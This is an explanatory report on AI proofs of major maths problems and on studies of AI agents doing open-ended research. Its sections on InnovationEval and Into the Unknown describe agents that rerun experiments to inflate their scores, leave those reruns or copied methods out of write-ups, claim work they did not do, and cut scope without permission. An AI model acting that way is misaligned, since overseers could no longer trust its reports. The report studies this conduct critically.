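The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most strongly confirmed of these results. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to work on the hypothesis, had proved something new about the zeta function but had not settled the hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

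The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct. Such a check can fail if the code proves a different, easier statement, so they used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the expert-reviewed definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. The checking program might also contain a bug, so they ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves.

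Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks with the help of Anthropic's coding agent. He confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This rules out a hidden assumption of something the proof was supposed to show.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from before AI. The Fields medallist James Maynard was excited by the proof but noted that nobody fully understands it yet (both quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, expects an argument that passes the computer's check to satisfy him too, but says he still has to work to understand it (Head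 Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*).

The Navier–Stokes solution also came with Lean code, but Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team showed in October that the code does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs, in which case the computer has checked a different proof from the one people have been reading.

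Only 127 of the 372 problems in the October release have Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI concedes that some of the other results could contain errors. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs. The outside mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed its contents.

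One of the October claims was that OpenAI's model had proved that the zeta function is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. Kontorovich said that a person who did this would instantly get a Fields Medal. The Riemann hypothesis implies this statement, so Alpöge's later proof of the hypothesis establishes it, whether or not the OpenAI model's argument is sound.

Several later announcements are still unverified claims. On 26 October OpenAI released what it said were a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast an algorithm can solve a certain problem. It also said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, is well defined, but it has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

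AIAIAI.FYI's *Research* page relays the mathematician Gil Kalai's summary of further claims in the papers of 24 November. He lists a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a solution to the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, a result on stochastic games, and a new kind of algorithm for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints). Kalai is summarizing OpenAI's claims, and his summary is not a check of the proofs.

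### Successes and attempts

A list of solved problems can make a model look more reliable than it is, because companies choose what to announce. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, roughly 9%. The true success rate could be higher, since OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, or lower, if some of the unchecked proofs are wrong. The company has not said which problems the model failed to solve. After the August results, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success, but had not spent much on each.

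It is also unclear how much help the models received. OpenAI says that nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one agent, and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. The Millennium problems were much more expensive. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for them, and only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI denies an academic's suggestion that the Navier–Stokes model may have drawn on his unpublished work.

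However, a low success rate matters less in mathematics than in surgery. A model that solves one open problem in ten is very useful if a computer can reject the bad proofs. A researcher who gets ten plausible proposals for a five-year programme, only one of them good, gains much less if it takes five years to find out which.

### Terence Tao's criticism

In September, Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by him and 24 other Fields medallists. They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many areas of mathematics, but object to AI companies' aims. They warn that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 of their colleagues have since signed the declaration.

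People who spend years on a proof also become experts, notice new questions and leave a record of which approaches fail. Tao said in March 2026 that AI can get from hypothesis to result without producing any of these benefits (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). In an October lecture, he called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to mathematics (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask what makes a proof valuable*). By November he was comparing AI companies' proofs to toxic waste, a by-product of training that the companies release after minimal cleanup. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) also reports his complaint that the models cannot explain the proofs they produce.

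In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026), another mathematician, argues that mathematics cannot become a service that simply returns answers, because people who lack mathematical understanding cannot work out what they need to know. On this view, the number of solved problems overstates how fast mathematics is advancing. Mathematicians can read and absorb proofs no faster than before, so this has become the new bottleneck. Alpöge's proof alone is 17 million lines of code.

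This criticism is mainly about the progress of human mathematics. It would also apply to AI progress if AI systems relied on human understanding to decide what to work on next. If they can build on proofs that nobody has understood, mathematicians could fall behind while AI keeps advancing. Mathematicians may also come to understand some of the proofs later, as they did when they wrote the companion paper on the unit distance problem, though they had only one proof to explain then, compared with hundreds now.

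### Work that nobody can check this way

The mathematical results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument from difficulty, that AI will progress slowly on whatever takes people longest to learn, because few skills take longer to learn than research mathematics. The results don't show whether AI is making similar progress on work that has no automatic checker like Lean.

People still made many of the choices in these projects. They gave OpenAI's model a list of 4,000 problems, most of them famous enough that their importance was already clear. Alpöge says that he steered the Riemann project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

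Another of OpenAI's papers of 24 November shows how a model can solve a problem without recognising which results matter. The paper claims to determine the theoretical speed limit for multiplying large grids of numbers. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one of its intermediate steps would answer a question about computer circuits that had been open since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *Модел на OpenAI реши 50-годишен проблем по информатика* reports that OpenAI had not presented this step as a discovery, and that Zamir does not know whether anyone there had noticed its significance. The step still needs independent checking. If it holds up, the model had produced one of the most important results in its field, but the paper used it only as a step towards another result. The model might have pointed out its importance if someone had asked.

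Some evidence suggests that AI is also improving at messier work. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both, with no sign of a plateau. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, though, so they are still very different from work like choosing a research agenda.

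Pass-or-fail judgements can also hide improvement. One researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, with one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge sees only six pixels before choosing between them. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction, and the number that models met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. But almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so pass-or-fail scoring makes the ability seem to appear suddenly.

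Someone who asks each new model for research ideas and rejects the ideas every time could be missing the same kind of gradual improvement. The analogy is limited, because the 14 requirements were based on a right answer that the 2018 paper supplied. Nobody can write such a list for a research programme that has not yet begun.

In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, Tao suggests as a rule of thumb that the amount of AI power people can use before the output turns to "slop" is roughly proportional to how strictly they verify it. If he is right, a better model helps much more with work that has strict checks than with work that depends on a few experienced people's judgement, even if the model is equally good at both.

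How much this matters over the next few years depends mainly on whether AI improves as quickly at work that is hard to check as it does at software tasks. Suppose the time horizon for hard-to-check work is ten times shorter than for software tasks, and both double every four months. AI's progress on hard-to-check work is then only about 13 months behind. If the horizon for that work doubles every eight months instead, the gap grows from tenfold to eightyfold in two years. METR's graph could look the same in both cases.

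## Experiments that give AI agents an open research question

Researchers have started giving AI agents an open research question, some computing power and several hours or days, to see how they do at work that a computer cannot check. The agent has to decide what would count as an answer, design the experiments and notice when an approach has failed. In most of the 2026 experiments, agents could do the engineering but did not produce research that experts would accept.

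The earliest results of the year come from models now far behind the best. ResearchGym, a benchmark of five AI research tasks, tested an agent built on GPT-5 three times on each task. The agent improved on the methods it was given in only one of the 15 runs, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) set 20 tasks from research on language models, such as building and filtering training data. Agents showed some promise on tasks that mostly required code, but did worse on long projects, where their weaknesses included impatience and poor use of computing power. They needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results.

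### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can invent something as useful as a recent human discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) and no internet access. Any method that improved performance as much as SDPO would have counted.

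Neither agent's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

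Both agents also inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation in the scores. If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above their average. Records of the agents' reasoning show that both recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both agents also described their methods as more original than they were.

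OpenAI and Anthropic released the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 before Epoch AI finished the study. Both models showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper, so they probably saw it in training. Astra got the highest score of any agent by building on a partial copy of SDPO, but did not mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments failed. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts scored as well as the original SDPO, and Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

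The target was demanding, however, because SDPO is a method that worked, and most people who try to invent a training method probably don't match it either. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same instructions and the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Anthropic's technology may also be more capable than Fable 5's results suggest, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

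### Questions from two unpublished papers

Much research can't be scored the way a training method can. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people who had just answered a research question to grade an agent's attempt at it, a method they call shadow evaluation. They used the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data a model receives no longer resembles the data it is suited to.

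The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, an agent had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for graphics chips, and full web access. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow, even though the experimenters had asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly.

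The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one agent found and fixed the fault. People had to fix one bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, but the agents dealt with the other technical problems themselves. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

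Both reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents ran into trouble when their first experiments failed, and Kirgis and colleagues identify five problems in the agents' logs.

The agents misjudged what counts as publishable research. They tested their hypotheses on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and treated the results as conclusive. In the data project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

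The agents also responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning their experiments. The experimenters had told them to get reviews from AI systems, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. In the personas project, Africa observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

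Neither agent started over when its approach failed. The one working on the data question tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but spent them on a paper arguing for the negative result. It could have started new copies of itself with no record of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used copies to start over.

Both agents managed their resources badly. They could check their remaining time and money at any moment, yet each spent less than half of its budget for model calls. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. Neither agent's behavior reflected the fact that an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

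Finally, the agents stopped following instructions as the project went on. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for this without review.

To test whether Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw was the problem, Kirgis and colleagues gave the data question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. Sol used real data that had changed over time, which the earlier agents had almost entirely failed to do. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper did not make a new contribution either.

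Extended reasoning helped somewhat. In trial runs without it, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more days or money would have made much difference, since the agents left so much of both unused.

### Agents that claim work they did not do

Kirgis and colleagues did not find their agents hiding failed experiments or inventing results in the final papers. Helper agents misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught each error. Agents did much worse on honesty in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a larger study by Lee, Kim and colleagues covering the natural sciences and computing.

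Ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They chose follow-ups that they believed were unpublished and would merit publication if done well. About half were exploratory, such as finding out how much noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The scientists also told the agents what a successful paper would have to show. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had no time limit. If it stopped early, the experimenters restarted it up to five times to check and improve its work.

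GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, along with their code and logs, against detailed lists of requirements. To pass, a paper had to be honest, complete and good enough by the scientist's standard, with no failures on any list. None of the 135 papers from nine agents passed.

The grader found at least one breach of honesty in most of the papers (114). The breaches included papers that did not match their code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the logs (85) and claims to have finished work that the agent had not done (68). Astra wrote an honest paper on 11 of the 15 topics, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents wrote none. Only one paper, by Astra, was both honest and complete, and it fell short of the scientist's standard.

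Some of these failures involved no intention to deceive. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings each, but the list in its program for starting the experiments left out one of the settings. Fable 5 built a checking program from the same list, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete even though four planned experiments had never started. Fable 5 kept relying on this result in later reviews.

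Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In 34, the agent identified a requirement it had missed but reported the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the amount of work without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote its paper after finding that its method did worse than the existing one on all three materials used to test whether it transferred. The scientist had asked for a method that worked, although reporting such a result can be good science.

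Working longer did not seem to help. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically ran for 19.5 hours and Sol for 2.9, but Sol met far more of the scientists' requirements.

### Choosing which experiment to run

In both of those studies, people supplied the research question. The models Tong and colleagues trained on citations could predict which papers others would take up, but nobody carried out the ideas the models proposed. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let agents choose their own experiments and then had every experiment run, including those the agents thought least promising.

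Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. It set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance of reaching it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then wrote the code and ran the experiments. Three AI models judged whether each experiment was valid and valuable, and two of those three had also searched for earlier work on the same idea.

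Of the 415 experiments, the judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those both went beyond the original paper and tested something not obvious. About 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, while 66% built on the paper and 24% checked one of its claims. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about two-thirds of the less obvious experiments that went beyond the papers.

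It was unclear whether the agents were good at picking the best of their own ideas. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent wrote down first matched it about as often. The estimated advantage of the agent's choice was three percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down their obvious experiments first and to rank their experiments in roughly the order they wrote them.

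Kanke measured the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result reached the threshold, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the usual success rate. A fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments did about as well as the agents, so their extra reading and planning had not measurably improved their forecasts.

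Many human researchers would also struggle to choose the best of their own five ideas, and the study has no human comparison. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, however they ranked it. But choosing poorly would matter more for a large training run than for these low-cost experiments, because a large run uses computing power that a company cannot then use for anything else. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

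### Keeping agents on a difficult question

If agents give up on hard questions too early, better organisation might help. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested this with Station, an environment in which six agents propose their own projects, run experiments, publish papers and read one another's work. Three agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5.

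Station has two rules that push agents to persist. Each agent must submit a research proposal to a supervisor, another AI agent, and stick to it for a fixed period. Agents must also stop regularly to consider whether human researchers would find their work important. The shadow evaluations also required a long period of exploration, but a helper agent could decide that the main agent had explored enough.

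Du and Chung chose three papers from ICLR, a major AI conference, and gave the agents each paper's main question and experimental set-up but not its findings. The agents could not use the web. Du and Chung had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts, and they counted how many of these appeared in the agents' final reports with supporting evidence.

| Subject of the original paper | Findings recovered by Station |
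|---|---|
| How an AI player plans in a box-pushing game | 75.8% |
| Hidden regularities in the outputs of a language model | 70.4% |
| How a simple neural network remembers and forgets | 41.9% |
| Average | 62.7% |

OpenAI's Codex, running several agents under central control, recovered 15.4% on average. Another system, The AI Scientist-v2, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model it used. Station's result for the box-pushing game fell from 75.8% to 57.9% without the supervisor and the regular reflection. How the agents were organised therefore made a large difference, so poor results from one set-up don't show what the same model could do in a better one.

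Station's agents were still weak at the deeper parts of the research. In the box-pushing task, they usually found where the AI player represented its plans, but did not discover that it planned both forwards and backwards. In the memory task, they often worked on improving the network's memory, where they could track their progress with a score, instead of explaining how it forgot. Du and Chung compare this to the streetlight effect, in which people search for something where the light is best instead of where they lost it.

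They also asked an author of the box-pushing paper to rate 24 agent proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave three-quarters of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on details that would reveal little about the main question.

Two more tests had no original paper to match. In one, the agents studied how a model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another model that trains only on number sequences. They found that a medium adjustment to the second model passed on the trait better than a large one. Human researchers independently published the same result after the agents' training data ended. The agents also found a way to make the large adjustment work, which Du and Chung believe is new.

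These are the strongest results for agents in this group of studies, but there are reasons for caution. Chung, who developed Station with Du, is also an author of the box-pushing paper. That paper appeared in 2025, so some of the models may have been trained on it. This alone cannot explain the 75.8%, however, because the other systems used similar or identical models and recovered less than 20% on that task. The score measures how many of the expected findings an agent recovered, not how much of its work was useful.

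### Papers that passed review

The best-known evidence that AI can already do publishable research comes from The AI Scientist-v2, a system made by Sakana AI. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at an ICLR workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it by prior agreement. Kirgis and colleagues also mention Zochi, a system made by Intology. In 2025 Intology reported that ACL, a major conference on language technology, had accepted one of Zochi's papers. People had helped prepare that paper and respond to its reviewers.

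These results show that an AI system can sometimes write a paper that reviewers would accept, but they are weak evidence of how often. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference, and reviewers may have only a few hours for a paper. NeurIPS tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes, although Sakana AI disclosed that it had submitted three.

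AI systems judged the 936 studies by agents in a 12-week trial on alphaXiv, a website where people discuss research papers. A large sample reduces the effect of luck but does not correct a bias the judges share. Kanke cites a study that found language models strongly inclined to approve research proposals when asked whether the proposals were sound. In the shadow evaluations, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own AI reviewer was stricter, but still usually gave a "weak reject" to papers the human experts rejected outright.

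### Ideas, execution, judgement or honesty

The studies disagree about where agents fail, partly because they tested different parts of research.

| Study | Ideas | Execution | Judgement of results | Honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and Bye | Little that was new | Weak even when the model knew the method | Continued with methods that did little | Inflated gains and originality |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Good at first, then narrower | Strong engineering | The main weakness | Mostly honest |
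| Lee and colleagues | People supplied the direction | Usually incomplete | Lenient checks of own work | 114 of 135 papers failed |
| Kanke | Many useful, few surprising | Other agents ran nearly all experiments | Own rankings added little | Not a main test |
| Du and Chung | Many minor questions | Good on early steps | Often preferred easier questions | Not a main test |

Agents can usually think of reasonable first ideas. They are weaker at finding a better idea after the first one fails, and at distinguishing an important question from an easy one. People who judge ideas before anyone tries them can miss these weaknesses. Kanke describes an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When researchers carried out both sets of ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

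The agents in the shadow evaluations did all the engineering, while models that knew about SDPO could not match it. These results are compatible because getting a method to work takes more than getting code to run. A researcher who knows the central idea of a training method still has to find suitable settings, work out why the first attempt failed and decide whether another attempt is worthwhile. This takes much of the same judgement that the agents lacked elsewhere.

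Judgement is the agents' most consistent weakness across the studies. They accepted their own work too easily, rejected good ideas on thin evidence, and kept going when they should have started again. This roughly matches Wei's account of verifiable tasks, because a computer can test whether a program runs but not whether an experiment answers an important question. Agents have done far better on tasks where they can use an automatic score to guide their work. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents beat human baselines, including one from alignment research.

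Honesty varied much more. Poor judgement can cause false reports, as it did when Fable 5 trusted its incomplete checklist, but the agents in InnovationEval recognised that their reruns were misleading. Honesty may have varied partly because InnovationEval rewarded a higher score, while the agents in the shadow evaluations could finish by writing a paper about a negative result. The studies also defined honesty differently. Lee and colleagues counted even one mismatch between a paper and its code, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to make results seem better than they were.

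Dishonest reports from an agent create extra work even when its research is good. If a researcher cannot trust the agent's summary, someone has to read its code and logs, and that checking adds to the human work that limits the whole process.

Despite these failures, agents may still contribute a lot to AI research. Paleka argues that an agent that cannot complete a project alone may still save people most of the time they spend on it. It is also unclear how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open questions like these. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis's co-author Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues expect rapid progress where results are easy to measure, such as making AI systems faster or cheaper to run, but doubt that this would lead to explosive progress overall. They argue that if bottlenecks such as judgement remain,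 Amdahl's law would keep the overall speed-up small.

### Few questions, old models and graders who knew the answer

InnovationEval has one target paper so far, the shadow evaluations had two questions, and Station's main test had three. Before the shadow evaluations, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If each paper had independently had that chance, both would have failed 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The low grades and the similar mistakes in every run are stronger evidence than the two rejections alone, but two questions cannot represent AI research as a whole.

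The human graders may also have been biased. Those in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they could have undervalued an unfamiliar approach. The same is true of the author who rated the proposals from Station. Narayanan and several of his colleagues are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate rapidly without people, though they disclose this and included people with other views in the project. The AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms as the experts, which suggests that bias was not the main reason for the rejections.

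AI graders avoid this problem, but they sometimes judge their own work. GPT-6 Astra was the judge in *Into the Unknown* and also got the best score. Two of the three models that assessed the value of experiments in *rTaste* had also proposed some of them. Neither study shows how people would have scored under the same grading. Human papers do not always match their code either, so some would probably fail a test that permits no mismatch.

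The models tested also become outdated quickly. Claude Opus 4.8, which ran the main shadow evaluations, had two successors by the time Lee and colleagues published their results, and none of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. *Into the Unknown* tested several generations of agents on the same 15 topics, which gives some idea of how fast they are improving.

| Model | Scientists' requirements met | Honesty requirements met |
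|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 98% |

The share of the scientists' requirements that the agent failed to meet fell from 40% with Opus 4.8 to 20% with Opus 5.5. The pass rate stayed at zero because a paper had to meet every requirement to pass. Suppose a paper must meet 20 independent requirements. An agent with an 80% chance of meeting each one would produce a fully acceptable paper about 1% of the time. At 95% it would do so about 36% of the time, and at 98% about 67%. Real requirements are not independent, and the last ones may be much harder than the rest, but a pass rate of zero is compatible with rapid improvement.

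## What AI companies' own records of research work show

Researchers at AI companies hand agents pieces of a project, check the results and step in when something goes wrong. They seldom leave an agent alone with a whole research question for six days. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of their researchers' everyday work with agents. These figures cover far more tasks than the experiments with research agents did, but the companies chose what to measure and what to publish.

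### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

To work out what share of AI research AI can do, someone first has to list what AI research consists of. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entries for computer scientists are so broad that one of them would cover almost anything done with a computer. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list made for leading AI companies, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI now sorts its agents' work into the same six phases:

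- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where resources should go.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
- Analyze: experiments, models, products in use and other people's work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

Epoch AI split a task into parts whenever it thought AI might automate those parts at very different times. It went into the most detail on tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

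It also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person directs most of the work. At level 4, which Epoch AI calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.

Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective. A count of automated tasks also doesn't show how much progress depends on each one, so a company could automate 55 of 60 tasks and still have to wait for people to do the other five. AI systems may not need to do every task on the list. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but AI systems might have other ways to share results.

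### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how its researchers used coding agents from January to August. A November report from OpenAI with the same main title extends the figures to October and gives the share of tasks that agents completed without help, grouped by how long the tasks would have taken a person.

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
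|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied much more between kinds of work than between these two lengths. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions and 29% at building environments for training and testing models.

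These rates only partly match the idea that AI is best at work that is easy to check. Building a training environment requires someone to decide what counts as good performance, so Wei and Karpathy would predict a low rate. But agents did worst at writing inference code, even though engineers can measure whether it gives the right output and how fast it runs. This work may be hard because inference code at a large company has to fit into a huge system that millions of people use. The rates also don't closely follow how much training people need for each task, since writing inference code and designing training environments are both specialist work, but launching a run is often routine.

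Researchers also helped with many of the successes in the earlier data. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. It also announced in that report that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human direction, so the announcement could be true even if agents fail most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks when working alone.

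OpenAI's agents made very few of the decisions. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced, though the amount of text is a poor measure of decision-making, because a project that takes thousands of lines to build can be canceled in one sentence.

### Who had the ideas behind GPT-6

OpenAI also asked its specialists where the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from, and they mostly credited people. iXBT reports that researchers in safety and in post-training (the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves) credited people with every core idea, although models had helped carry them out. Pretraining specialists said they had developed some solutions together with the Codex agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas.

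InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September as the first model that earlier models had played a substantial role in training. If the report is correct, this is consistent with the above, because a model can do much of the work of training its successor without contributing any of the main ideas.

The researchers may have overstated their own contributions, because they were judging how much credit they deserved, and people tend to remember their own part in an idea better than a suggestion that prompted it. Their answers are also somewhat out of date, because the core ideas for a model released in September probably came months earlier, when agents were completing half as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

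OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining specialist was sure of being better than AI at recognizing which ideas deserve attention, but not at all sure that this would last.

### Why the success rates may mislead

Researchers decide which tasks to give to agents, so a success rate can change even when the agents don't. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks researchers delegate and inference the rest, agents complete 30% of tasks overall. If monitoring grows to two-fifths, they complete 47%.

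Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Monitoring and technical help, the two categories with the highest success rates in the later figures, were among those that grew notably between January and August. However, OpenAI also found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as agents improved, which would lower the success rate. The November comparison partly addresses this problem by holding estimated task length fixed, but two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

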